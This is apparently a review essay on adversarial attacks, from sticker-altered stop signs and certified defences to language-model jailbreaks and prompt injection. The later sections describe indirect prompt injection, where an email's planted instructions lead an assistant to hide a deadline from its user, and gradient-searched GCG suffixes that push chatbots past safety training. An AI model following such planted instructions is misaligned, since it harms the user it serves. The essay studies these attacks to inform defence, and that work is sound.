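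If changes of 8/255 don't alter a picture's correct label, as researchers generally assume, then the best model still loses 20 points to perturbations that shouldn't matter. Closing that gap with larger models alone seems to require a lot of compute. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) similarly argues that adversarial training still works in tests, but scales poorly with model size and doesn't protect against kinds of attack it wasn't trained on. According to the paper, no defence yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness for deployed systems that take both images and text.

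The failure to carry over matters most for road signs. Stickers change pixels by far more than the limit of 8, so the best model's score of 73.71% is almost no guide to how well it would classify signs with stickers on them. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels across, and none of the ten classes is a road sign.

Adversarially trained networks can also do worse than ordinary ones in bad weather. In an example by Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network correctly classified 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy simulated fog, while three adversarially trained networks correctly classified between 22.0% and 38.8%. The fog result would matter to a carmaker, even though adversarial training helped on average across all the kinds of image damage in that collection.

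### Guarantees for noise and for patches

Some defences come with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can succeed, which ends the cycle of claims and broken claims for that limit. The survey by Yan and Yin treats *randomised smoothing* as one of the two most promising defences, along with adversarial training. It works with any classifier *f*:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise with standard deviation *σ* to every pixel value in each.
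2. Classify all the copies with *f*.
3. Return the most common label.

Suppose *f* gives the winning label to a share *p*_A of noisy copies and the runner-up to a share *p*_B. The result is then certain to stay the same for every perturbation with an *L*₂ size below

*R* = (*σ*/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28. The proof doesn't depend on how the network works. Altering the picture shifts all the noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with *σ*, the old and new distributions of copies mostly overlap, so the shares of the vote can't change much. In practice, the defender has to estimate the two shares from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. Classifying the copies also takes time, and a moving car has little time to spare.

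With *σ* = 0.5, *p*_A = 0.9 and *p*_B = 0.1, the radius *R* is 0.64, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. More noise doesn't always increase the radius, because it also makes the picture harder to classify. If raising *σ* to 1 changes *p*_A to 0.6 and *p*_B to 0.4, the radius shrinks to 0.25.

Turning one pixel from white to black changes three colour values by 1 each, which is an *L*₂ distance of √3, or 1.73, well beyond 0.64. A six-by-six-pixel black sticker on a white background has a distance of √108, or 10.4. Noise-based guarantees with a radius of 0.64 therefore don't cover stickers.

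A guarantee against patches must hold for any change within a limited area of the picture. Covering parts of the picture can provide this guarantee. Suppose a photo of a stop sign is divided into nine squares, and the attacker's sticker fits inside one of them. Software makes nine copies of the photo, blacks out a different square in each, and classifies them all. It accepts a label only if all nine copies receive it, and otherwise raises an alarm.

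In one of the nine copies, the black square hides the sticker completely. That copy is identical to the one the software would have made from a clean photo, so the sticker cannot affect it. If the classifier labels that copy "stop", it cannot label all nine copies Speed Limit 45. The defender can check this in advance by blacking out each square of a clean photo in turn. If the classifier answers "stop" all nine times, no sticker of that size can produce an accepted wrong label on that photo.

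The conditions are strict, though. A sticker could lie across the border between two squares, so real masks have to be larger and overlap enough that at least one fully covers the sticker wherever it is. The defender must also know the size of the patch in advance. With two stickers, as in some of the stop sign attacks from 2018, the software would have to cover every pair of squares, which takes 36 copies instead of nine, and the classifier would have to recognise the sign with two ninths of it hidden. A poster over the sign's whole face leaves no part of the original for the classifier to use. An attacker who only wants the car to miss the sign may succeed even if the software raises an alarm, unless the alarm makes the car slow down.

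### Checks across frames, maps and other sensors

*Weighted Average Precision* (Li and Velipasalar, 2020) proposed a check that uses successive video frames, which give a car information that a single picture lacks. Software makes a second version of each frame with fewer brightness levels and runs the detector on both. The detector should give similar results for ordinary objects in both versions, but a delicate perturbation may stop working when the brightness levels change.

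The difficulty is measuring how much two lists of boxes differ. Small, distant objects appear and disappear from the lists even in clean video, so Li and Velipasalar give large boxes more weight. They add up the differences in position and confidence for objects in both lists, and add a penalty for each object in only one. The system raises an alarm if the difference stays above a threshold for longer than the tracker would keep a lost object, because a shorter disturbance shouldn't affect the tracker.

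The comparison of single frames was tested on two collections of driving video, with YOLO v3 as the detector. It was more accurate than a standard measure of detection quality in 27 of 30 tests. The attacks were random noise, changes in brightness and a Carlini and Wagner perturbation inserted into the video files. None was an adaptive attack on the comparison itself. Two years earlier, Athalye and colleagues had defeated a reduction in brightness levels that others had used to protect a classifier.

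A printed pattern might get past such a check even if it was not designed to. Its designer has already averaged over changes in light, distance and camera noise, so after a mild change in brightness levels it should still cause the same wrong answer in both versions of the frame. The waiting period is also a weakness, because tracker hijacking needs only about three frames. An alarm that waits until the tracker would drop a lost object would come too late.

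The spatial memorization in some production cars also combines evidence over time, but it makes it easier to fool the car into detecting a sign that isn't there (an appearing attack). Adding lidar helps little because it can't read signs.

Maps are a more promising defence. Mobileye pointed to them when McAfee's strip of tape caused a 35 sign to be read as 85, and a car with the road's usual limit on its map could have rejected that reading. A map could also show the location of a permanent stop sign that the car's detector has missed. Maps help less against a plausible false sign, such as a lower limit at roadworks, because the car can't ignore every sign missing from its map. It is still unclear how much maps protect real cars, and the four-car study couldn't settle this because its signs weren't on any map.

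## Surveys, incident records and vehicle rules

A map that records a stop sign also helps when the sign has blown over or been stolen. Tests of defences rarely include such cases, although removing a sign takes less skill than computing an adversarial sticker. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked why an attacker would use the sticker instead of removing the sign.

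### A sign that anyone can knock over

In the paper, Gilmer and colleagues, including Ian Goodfellow, who co-developed the fast gradient sign method, criticise research on defences. Well over fifty papers had all assumed that the attacker gets a random picture, may change it only within a small norm bound, and wins if the model gets it wrong. Many of these papers gave security as their reason, often using a self-driving car and a stop sign as the example. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need the change to be undetectable, but found none.

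Someone who wants self-driving cars to crash at a particular junction can put a bag over the stop sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it over. These methods require no knowledge of machine learning and work in any light and from any distance. A computed sticker takes effort and expertise, and it may not transfer to the car's model. The later tests on four production cars support this concern about transfer, since nearly all the attacks failed.

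Signs fall over in the wind, and people wear T-shirts with road signs printed on them. Carmakers therefore have to build cars that can cope with missing and false signs even if nobody ever attacks the signs deliberately.

Other popular examples have similar problems. A driver could compute a licence plate design that traffic cameras misread, but a reading error would only send the photo to a human reviewer. Fake mud or a clear spray that overexposes the photo would keep the reviewer from reading the plate too. At a guarded entrance, an impostor would rather wear a good prosthetic disguise than glasses that fool only the software.

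A defence can help an attacker who submits an unaltered picture and hopes the model gets it wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the *test set attack*. It would succeed more than twice as often against Mądry's CIFAR-10 network after adversarial training as before.

Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors here, and the paper prints his view separately. He thought the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. For example, an attacker who wants a car to miss a particular stop sign gains little if the car misreads one stop sign in a thousand at random.

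### What a subtle change adds

Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny and may go undiscovered for longer. People will probably report a bag over a stop sign sooner than a few stickers that look like graffiti. But a visible change can have the same advantages if it looks harmless, like McAfee's strip of tape.

A computed pattern can also be selective. An altered stop sign might affect only the cars whose software misreads it, while a missing one endangers everyone at the junction. Human drivers would still stop at the altered sign, so nobody would have much reason to inspect it. The licence plate is the paper's closest example, because the driver may want it to look normal to a police officer. Selectivity is probably the best security argument for computed patterns, since knocking a sign over can't target only one company's cars. The attacker would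 still need a reason to target those cars and a pattern that works on them.

Adversarial examples are worth studying even without attackers, though. Gilmer and colleagues write in their conclusion that errors found by an adversary are still errors and "worth removing if possible". A deliberate search can find failures that random testing would miss, and a carmaker could use it to look for the worst combination of dirt, shadow and viewing angle on a sign.

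Whether this helps depends on which changes the search allows. According to the paper, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended small pixel changes as a toy problem that was easy to score, hoping solutions would carry over to harder ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on the network that Mądry's group had trained to recognise handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within the norm bound it was designed for. Their attack could change the background by any amount, but not the digit or the pixels next to it. The digits stayed readable, but the network's accuracy fell to zero.

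They also drew a line across each picture at a random angle. This required no knowledge of the network, and it took a median of six tries to cause a mistake. Small pixel changes alone are therefore a poor test of reliability. Gilmer and colleagues suggest leaving whole families of changes out of the training data and testing the model on those.

### When a defence is worth its cost

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, put the tradeoff into a formula. Let *A* be the accuracy of an ordinary model, *z* the accuracy that a defence costs on ordinary inputs, and *p* the share of inputs that are attacks. Every attack fools the ordinary model, the defended model handles attacks as well as it handles anything else, and all errors cost the same. The defence then breaks even when

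*p* · *A* = *z*

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the defence may cost at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy.

The assumption about the defended model is generous. If its accuracy under attack is only *r*, the condition becomes

*p* · *r* = (1 − *p*) · *z*

For the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench's list, *r* is 73.71% and *z* is 1.1 percentage points, so *p* is about 1.5%, or one attacked picture in 68. If the same figures held for road signs, which nobody has shown, attackers would have to alter more than about one sign in 68 before the defence prevented more errors than it caused. Altered signs are surely much rarer than that.

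The answer changes if attacks do more harm than ordinary errors. An attacker can choose the most dangerous junction, while ordinary misreadings mostly happen where they do little damage. If a successful attack did 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the defence would break even if about one sign in 67,000 were altered. Raff and colleagues make a similar point about loans: a bank may recover money it lent by mistake, but not money that a fraudster has moved abroad.

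They advise most companies not to build robust models and to look first at other ways of reducing the risk. They make exceptions for systems where attacks are realistic and damaging.

### What companies told researchers

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), all from Microsoft, interviewed 28 organisations. At each, they spoke to the developers of its machine-learning models and the people who handled security. They asked whether the organisation protected its models, and which attack from a list would harm it most.

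Three organisations said they secured their machine-learning systems, 22 said they didn't, and three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer. Only six organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst was more worried about fraudulent emails and malware, and said attacks on models looked "futuristic".

Ten organisations named *poisoning*, in which an attacker tampers with the training data, as the most harmful attack. Two named adversarial examples, and none named adversarial examples in the physical world. (The published counts add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations.) Kumar and colleagues point out that this may be because the organisations had no physical products such as cars or drones. Ten worked in cybersecurity and five in healthcare, and no carmaker took part, so the interviews don't show whether carmakers were prepared.

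Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever got around their AI systems. Twenty-four said yes, but only five described an attack on machine learning itself. Others described stolen data or hijacked computers, or gave no usable details.

Two of the five were cases of poisoning. In one, workers who feared that automation would replace them had stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data. The other three were cases of *evasion*, the security term for altering an input to fool a trained model. In one of these, job seekers spammed a recruitment system to find out what worked. In the other two, image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles led to dangerous path planning. The people who reported these two cases doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose, though they sound like the attack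 that researchers had warned about.

Respondents who thought evasion was irrelevant to their work mostly said that outsiders couldn't reach the inputs, that evasion didn't apply to their product, or that nobody would have a motive. The first reason doesn't hold for a car, because anyone can put something in front of its camera.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger survey, in which 271 practitioners answered questions about outsiders' access to their data, models and outputs. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could both submit inputs and see the model's internals, which a white-box attack requires. Another 34.6% let outsiders submit inputs but not access the model.

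The attacks in eight of the eleven black-box papers in the comparison needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents allowed a number in that range. About 15% allowed fewer than 100, a similar share set no limit, and 36.5% allowed no queries. Grosse and colleagues concluded that researchers often give the attacker too much access, and called for more work on transfer attacks, in which the attacker gets no feedback from the target.

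About 9% of the respondents, or roughly 25 people, worked for carmakers or their suppliers, but the published figures don't separate their answers from the rest. A production car doesn't fit neatly into these categories. Anyone can show it any number of signs, but they have to print each sign and drive past it, and the result appears as an icon on the dashboard. An attack that needs 500 queries would take a dedicated attacker weeks, unless they tested most of the signs on a surrogate model first.

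### Attackers who guess

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. The title came from a research seminar in July 2022, where people from industry kept saying that real attackers guess.

They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to spot web pages that imitate well-known brands. In July 2022, the detector was unsure about some 9,000 pages and passed them to human experts. Most were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined 100 of the evasive pages and found simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo, that a person could do by hand in any image editor.

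This is good evidence that crude tricks work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses computed attacks, because the sample contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A well-computed attack would make the detector classify the page as harmless with high confidence, so the experts would never have seen it.

The group also studied a 2021 contest in which teams altered phishing pages to get past a detector they couldn't inspect. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-place team needed 608 and was the first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Research papers usually measure the effort behind an attack in queries, which would make the winners' attack look easier even though the third-place team finished sooner.

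Facebook's spam filter shows why an attack on a single model may achieve little. It has several layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attackers who try many variants, and deep learning is used mostly in the last layer, which few events reach. The filter's response is delayed, so a spammer can't easily tell what triggered it. A car is easier to study in this respect because its display shows the result within seconds.

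People already commonly evaded content filters when Gilmer and colleagues wrote in 2018. People who illegally streamed boxing matches cropped the picture or filmed a television screen to get past copyright filters, and spammers put their text into images. One respondent to the 2022 survey had seen users test different comments against spam and abuse filters and share what got through. All of these people used adversarial examples in the broad sense, because they deliberately altered an input to fool a model, but none of them is known to have computed a perturbation.

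Gilmer and colleagues cite a successful attack on the iPhone's face unlock, but it was a demonstration, not a theft. Neither the surveys nor the 2022 search of the incident database turned up a confirmed case of anyone outside research attacking a car's vision system on the road, either with computed stickers or with crude changes meant to fool the software. The closest cases are the two reports of dangerous path planning, which were probably ordinary errors.

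An incident database contains only what somebody noticed and reported. If a car ran a stop sign because of stickers, an investigator might well attribute it to an ordinary missed detection. On whether real attackers compute gradients, Apruzzese and colleagues wrote in their conference slides, "We cannot prove it (yet)". Their search is also several years old. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still cited them for the claim that no real attacker is known to have used gradients, but it covers only network intrusion detection.

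### What the rules ask of carmakers

Carmakers have to prepare for attacks even without a confirmed case. UN Regulation 155, adopted in 2020, makes cybersecurity a condition for approving vehicles in the countries that apply it, which don't include the United States. The EU has applied the regulation to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024.

The regulation requires a manufacturer to show an approval authority that it has a system for managing cyber risks over a vehicle's whole life. The manufacturer must identify the risks to each vehicle type, reduce them, test whether the measures work, and watch for attacks once the cars are on the road. The regulation doesn't set a test for sign-reading systems, such as recognising a stop sign with stickers on it. A manufacturer could include altered signs among the risks it assesses, but it and the authority largely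 decide how thoroughly it tests for them.

*Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (2021), by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives non-binding guidance on AI in vehicles. According to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild (2021), the report warns that the usual approach to securing digital systems isn't enough for vehicles that use AI for tasks a human driver used to do. It asks companies to consider weaknesses specific to AI across the whole supply chain. The supply chain matters for sign readers because a carmaker may buy the camera and its software from a supplier, as Tesla once did from Mobileye.

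The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is more explicit. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures against "adversarial examples or model evasion", meaning inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake. The article doesn't set a minimum accuracy under attack or specify which attacks a system must withstand.

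Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars, however, because Article 2 of the Act exempts high-risk systems in products covered by certain older EU laws, including the law on vehicle approval, from most of the Act's requirements. The Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new technical rules for AI safety components under vehicle law. The date from which a carmaker must protect a sign reader against adversarial examples therefore depends on when the Commission writes such rules and what they require, not on the Act's own deadlines for high-risk systems.

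## How chatbots changed the security question

The 2022 search of the AI Incident Database found no case that involved adversarial examples or gradients. But the database also covers an incident from that year in which attackers took over a Twitter bot that ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-3 just by writing instructions to it in ordinary English. One of the database's reports on the incident, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), is a copy of the blog post that named this kind of attack.

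Researchers who put stickers on stop signs wanted to know whether a small change to an input could make a model mislabel it. With chatbots, the question became whether any input at all could make a system say or do something it shouldn't.

### From wrong labels to unwanted instructions

Early attacks on text models mostly had the same aim as attacks on images. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) lists attacks on question answering and document classification from 2017 and on sentiment analysis from 2018. Each of these tasks has a correct answer, and the attacker alters the text until the model gives a wrong one. The paper also lists work from 2019 on making a language model continue a text with something toxic. This was already a different kind of goal, because a continuation has no correct answer.

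Getting a model to produce outputs its developer had ruled out became a much more common goal when developers began training chatbots to refuse harmful requests. Some users want those outputs, and an input that gets a chatbot to produce them is called a *jailbreak*. Early jailbreaks were social engineering, such as lying about who was asking and why, and people found them by talking to the chatbot.

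*Prompt injection* got its name in September 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. Riley Goodside had shown on Twitter that if someone asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence containing an order to write something else, GPT-3 could follow the order. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the attack after SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form field meant for a name. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, but a language model receives both as one stretch of text. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison wrote that he had "no idea how to reliably beat" it.

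Goodside typed the hostile sentence himself. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker could work remotely, without being the person using the model. Their paper, *Not what you've signed up for*, describes *indirect* prompt injection, in which the attacker puts the text on a web page or in a message and another person's assistant reads it later. They demonstrated it on applications they had built and on real systems, including Microsoft's Bing Chat.

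### A stop sign and an email assistant

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a useful counterpart to the stop sign example. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One of the emails is a fake advertisement containing instructions for the assistant. If the attack works, the assistant marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary.

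| | Altered stop sign | Email with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Anyone who can reach the sign | Anyone who can send the user an email |
| What they control | Stickers on the sign | The text of one email |
| Limit on the input | A norm bound on image files; on the road, people must still see a stop sign | Almost none |
| Success | The car misreads or misses the sign | The assistant hides the deadline |
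| Who is harmed | People in the car and at the junction | The user, who misses the deadline |

The two cases resemble each other more than either resembles a jailbreak. In both, an outsider tampers with something the system has to read, and the person relying on the system suffers. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and controls the whole request. The developer wants to prevent the output, which may put people the user has never met at risk.

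Researchers set different limits on inputs to image classifiers and chatbots because they define failure differently for each. An attacker who may change a picture freely can replace a cat with a dog, and a classifier that then answers "dog" is right. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that image researchers ruled this out with norm bounds, which limit how much a picture can change. A chatbot that gives instructions for making explosives has failed whatever the user wrote, so a bound on the request would not serve a similar purpose.

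Prompt injection fits neither pattern. Marking an email as read is correct if the user asked for it and a failure if a stranger did, so nobody can judge the output without knowing whose instruction it follows. A filter for harmful content may miss the attack for the same reason.

Both attackers may need to avoid suspicion, but in different places. Stickers on a road sign have to pass for graffiti. The user of an email assistant may never open the fake advertisement, so the attacker mainly needs the assistant's summary to look normal. Dziemian and colleagues therefore required most attacks to leave no trace in the final reply. The full record of the assistant's actions might reveal the attack, but few users will read a long log.

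When a model is an *agent*, meaning it can use tools such as a mail program or a browser, the harm is an action, for example deleting a file or sending a message to a stranger.

### Searching for words instead of pixel values

In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues tried to find harmful inputs for chatbots by computer, as others had done for images. They chose toxic language as the forbidden output because a program can check for it with a list of words. The attacker controls some text *x*, with a fixed part of the conversation, *a*, before it and another, *b*, after it. If Gen stands for the model's reply, the attack succeeds when

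isToxic(Gen(*a* + *x* + *b*)) = true

The plus signs join the pieces of text. As with spam, words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixels can, so the attack is harder to optimise than one on an image. A chatbot also produces its reply one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so checking a long reply means running the model many times.

Carlini and colleagues avoided the long check by aiming only at the start of the reply. A model that begins with something harmful tends to continue in the same way, so the search can look for text that makes a short harmful opening *t* likely:

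maximise *P*(*t* | *a* + *x* + *b*)

They tried two existing search methods on three models, with up to 30 tokens under the attacker's control. The stronger method, ARCA, gave these success rates:

| Model | Attacker's text before the question | Attacker's text after the question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, not trained as a chatbot | 67% | 84% |
| LLaMA, no safety training | 2% | 61% |
| Vicuna, trained to avoid harmful replies | 6% | 8% |

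Vicuna's low attack success rate of 8% must be at least partly due to weak search methods rather than safety training. LLaMA, which had no safety training, was just as hard to attack when the attacker's text came before the question. The researchers confirmed that the search was weak by using test cases where brute force could find a successful input, which even the best search methods missed.

Related models that also accept images were easy to attack by altering the pixels, so Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text attacks would eventually work just as well.

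The following month, Zou and colleagues published a much better attack in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). It searches for a string of tokens, or *suffix*, to put at the end of a request so that the chatbot begins by agreeing to it. The method, called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to suggest replacement tokens and then tests them on the model. The paper's references, which include the original papers on the fast gradient sign method and on transfer, show its debt to image research.

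GCG needs far more computation than an attack on an image. It runs 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to find a 20-token suffix, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). Mądry's group had used 20 steps to attack CIFAR-10 images. The suffixes also tend to be gibberish that a human reader would notice, but a user attacking a chatbot doesn't need to hide them.

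### How much research, and on what

In a 2019 talk, Carlini said there were over 1,000 papers on adversarial machine learning, with more than one new paper a day. He also kept a list of papers on adversarial examples, which had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025. Waseda University's *New pages* announced a continuation of the list, which uses a classifier to select new preprints that resemble the earlier entries. By 1 September 2026, the university had added 2,806 papers from a period of less than a year, or about eight a day.

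That count is rough because the classifier keeps any paper it scores at 40% or more, and some of those probably don't belong. Papers are grouped by month, not by subject, but their titles show that work on images continues. The August 2026 papers include work on traffic sign recognition and on clothing designed to fool person detectors, alongside work on prompt injection and jailbreaks.

In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) counted how many of 932 papers on the security of language models, from 2023 to the first half of 2026, covered each type of attack. The researchers work for the security company Palo Alto Networks and took the papers from a database run by another company, Promptfoo. They used a Gemini model to extract the attacks from each paper, merged different names for the same attack, and sorted the results using both name matching and a language model.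 Jailbreaking attacks appeared in 712 papers and prompt injection in 192, with some papers counted under both.

People who checked 200 of the model's classifications agreed with 92% of them, and jailbreaking leads by enough that a few misclassified papers wouldn't change the order. The selection of papers is a bigger source of uncertainty, because Promptfoo doesn't publish its inclusion criteria.

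In the second half of 2023, 92% of the distinct attacks aimed to get past a model's safety training. By the first half of 2026, this had fallen to 74%, while the share that aimed to hijack a system or its tools had risen from 5% to 16%. Researchers were paying more attention to the actions models take, in addition to the text they produce.

General lists of threats now cover attacks on both image classifiers and chatbots. The US standards agency NIST published editions of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2, in January 2024 and March 2025. Both editions separate predictive AI, such as a sign classifier, from generative AI, such as a chatbot. The 2025 edition renamed attacks by the user from "direct prompt injection" to "direct prompting attacks", which distinguishes them more clearly from attacks that use text planted by an outsider.

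MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attackers' techniques, has separate entries for evading a model, prompt injection and jailbreaks. The security organisation OWASP instead treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, which it put first in both the 2023 and 2025 editions of its list of the ten main risks for language-model applications. Researchers have since used the list to organise tests, as in *Benchmarking LLAMA Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 For LLM Applications* (2026).

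*Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) treats adversarial examples, prompt injection and jailbreaks against image-reading models as one category because their methods are similar, and distinguishes them by purpose. This grouping is reasonable for someone designing an attack, but it matters a great deal to a defender whether the attacker is the user or a stranger.

### What carried over from image research

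Attacks on language models can transfer from one model to another, but as unevenly as altered road signs did. In a public competition run by the company Gray Swan AI, Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on several families of models. They also published 95 attacks that worked on the open-weight model Qwen but on none of the closed models. Participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, so the results may overstate how well an unchanged attack transfers.

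As in image research, defences for language models need to be tested with adaptive attacks, although many researchers seem to have forgotten this. Nasr and colleagues complain that researchers often test these defences only against a fixed collection of old attacks, or against a general method such as GCG without adjusting it to the defence. They consider this worse than the state of image research a decade earlier. To show why this matters, they attacked 12 published defences using gradients, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model proposes changes, and human attackers.

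They broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The table gives some examples.

| Defence | What it does | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting; Prompt Sandwiching | Marks the trusted text; repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
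| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on prompt injections | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | – | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its actions | – | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

How well MELON worked depended on what the attacker knew, much as with black-box and white-box attacks on images. Its designers relied on the attacker not knowing what happened in the second run, but the search often succeeded without that knowledge. When the attacker knew the design, MELON did little to stop the attacks.

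MetaSecAlign failed because training on a fixed set of attacks teaches a model to resist those attacks but not necessarily new ones, a problem image researchers would recognise. Mądry's network did better because its training procedure generated new attacks against it at every step. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, describe a similar idea for language models, GPT-Red, in which an attacking model keeps producing new attacks to make the defending model more resistant.

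These experiments didn't measure how much effort it takes to break a defence. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker a lot of computation, and they concede that filters can stop unsophisticated attacks. A company might sensibly keep a filter that a determined attacker can beat, as long as it doesn't treat the filter as a guarantee.

### Has the field made progress?

Rando and colleagues think the field has made very little progress on language models. The title of their paper's 2026 ICML version bluntly denies any. They argue that researchers failed to solve a simple problem and moved on to harder ones. Resistance to small pixel changes was easy to define and measure, but even that remains largely unsolved.

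Success rates for jailbreaks are themselves uncertain. Early researchers checked replies for certain phrases, while later ones usually asked another language model to judge whether a reply was harmful. Such judges often count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the content is useless. An attacker may also be able to fool the judge. A defence that filters replies with a model similar to the judge can get an almost perfect score while missing the same harmful replies that the judge misses.

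Measuring how much a defence harms normal performance is also harder for chatbots. For an image classifier, researchers can report how much accuracy it loses on ordinary pictures. A chatbot has no single task, and one that refused every request would be safe but useless. Any fair test has to include many harmless requests, and someone has to decide which of them the chatbot should answer.

Prompt injection is easier to score when the attacker wants a specific action, such as sending an email, because software can check whether the assistant did it. But Rando and colleagues point out that a realistic test needs a working set of tools and tasks, which takes a lot of effort to build. Researchers therefore often simulate the tools or use another model as the judge, which makes the scores uncertain again.

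The strongest attack is also harder to find for language models. PGD gave image researchers a test that took little compute and was fairly reliable, at least against defences that didn't obscure the gradient. For language models, gradient methods take a lot of compute and often work less well than attacks people devise themselves. If nobody can find the worst input, a defender can't train against it, and a low success rate may only mean that the attackers weren't very good.

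Attackers may also have more power than they did in image research. Some researchers want models that stay safe even after someone retrains them. Nobody asked this of an image classifier, since an attacker who can retrain it can simply make it inaccurate. Many chatbots are also closed systems that their developers update without notice, so another group may be unable to repeat a test a few months later.

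The lack of a shared test makes comparisons harder still. Iyer and colleagues sorted attacks into a grid of four goals and six kinds of technique. Three widely used benchmarks, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, together covered at most six of the 24 cells, and HarmBench shared no cells with the other two. Five cells contained no known attacks, which makes the gap a little smaller. The researchers also found GCG under 29 different names, so it is hard to tell which papers tested the same attack.

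The opposite view is that the old problem was too artificial and researchers have now moved on to a real one. In 2018 Gilmer's group had already questioned whether any attacker needed tiny pixel changes. Nasr and colleagues add that image research was an odd branch of computer security because an algorithm that needed little computing power could find attacks better than any person, while elsewhere in the field people find the important attacks and use software to help them. On this view, a competition in which people write whatever they like imitates a real attacker better than a search within a norm bound does.

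Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants, whose attacks succeeded in every scenario that the researchers compared directly with an automated search. The search succeeded in 69% of them. The participants' results were combined, and a scenario counted as a success if any one of them succeeded, so the comparison doesn't show that a typical person beats the software. The combined result still matters to defenders because they have to worry about an attacker's best attempt.

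Rando and colleagues discuss this objection and don't reject it. They distinguish research meant to expose real weaknesses from research meant to explain them, and think each should have its own standards. Showing that people can manipulate a deployed chatbot is useful even if "harm" is hard to define. They would prefer to use small, precise problems to find out whether defences are improving in general.

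That seems right, but image research shows the drawback of precise problems. RobustBench's scores are easy to compare because the rules stay the same, but we can learn almost nothing from them about attacks that use stickers on stop signs. A narrow, precise problem for chatbots, such as jailbreaks limited to a short prefix, could have the same drawback.

Some researchers expect jailbreaks to be easier to prevent than misread images, because a chatbot's forbidden outputs are forbidden whatever the input. A chatbot should never explain how to make a bomb, whereas an image classifier should answer "guacamole" for a picture of guacamole but not for a picture of a cat. Rando and colleagues reply that a chatbot can give the same knowledge in many forms. A user can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless, and it is hard to say which of them the chatbot should have refused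 to answer.

### Fewer successful attacks and stronger attackers

The best argument for progress is that newer models are harder to attack. In the competition reported in March 2026, 464 people made about 272,000 prompt injection attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of them, about 3%, succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, but the success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

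A 0.5% success rate is less reassuring for someone who faces repeated attacks. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 200 attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. Participants also kept succeeding at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition, with no sign that they were running out of ideas.

The attackers could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A stranger sending an email would normally lack this information. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn. They didn't test attacks that develop over several turns, which might work better.

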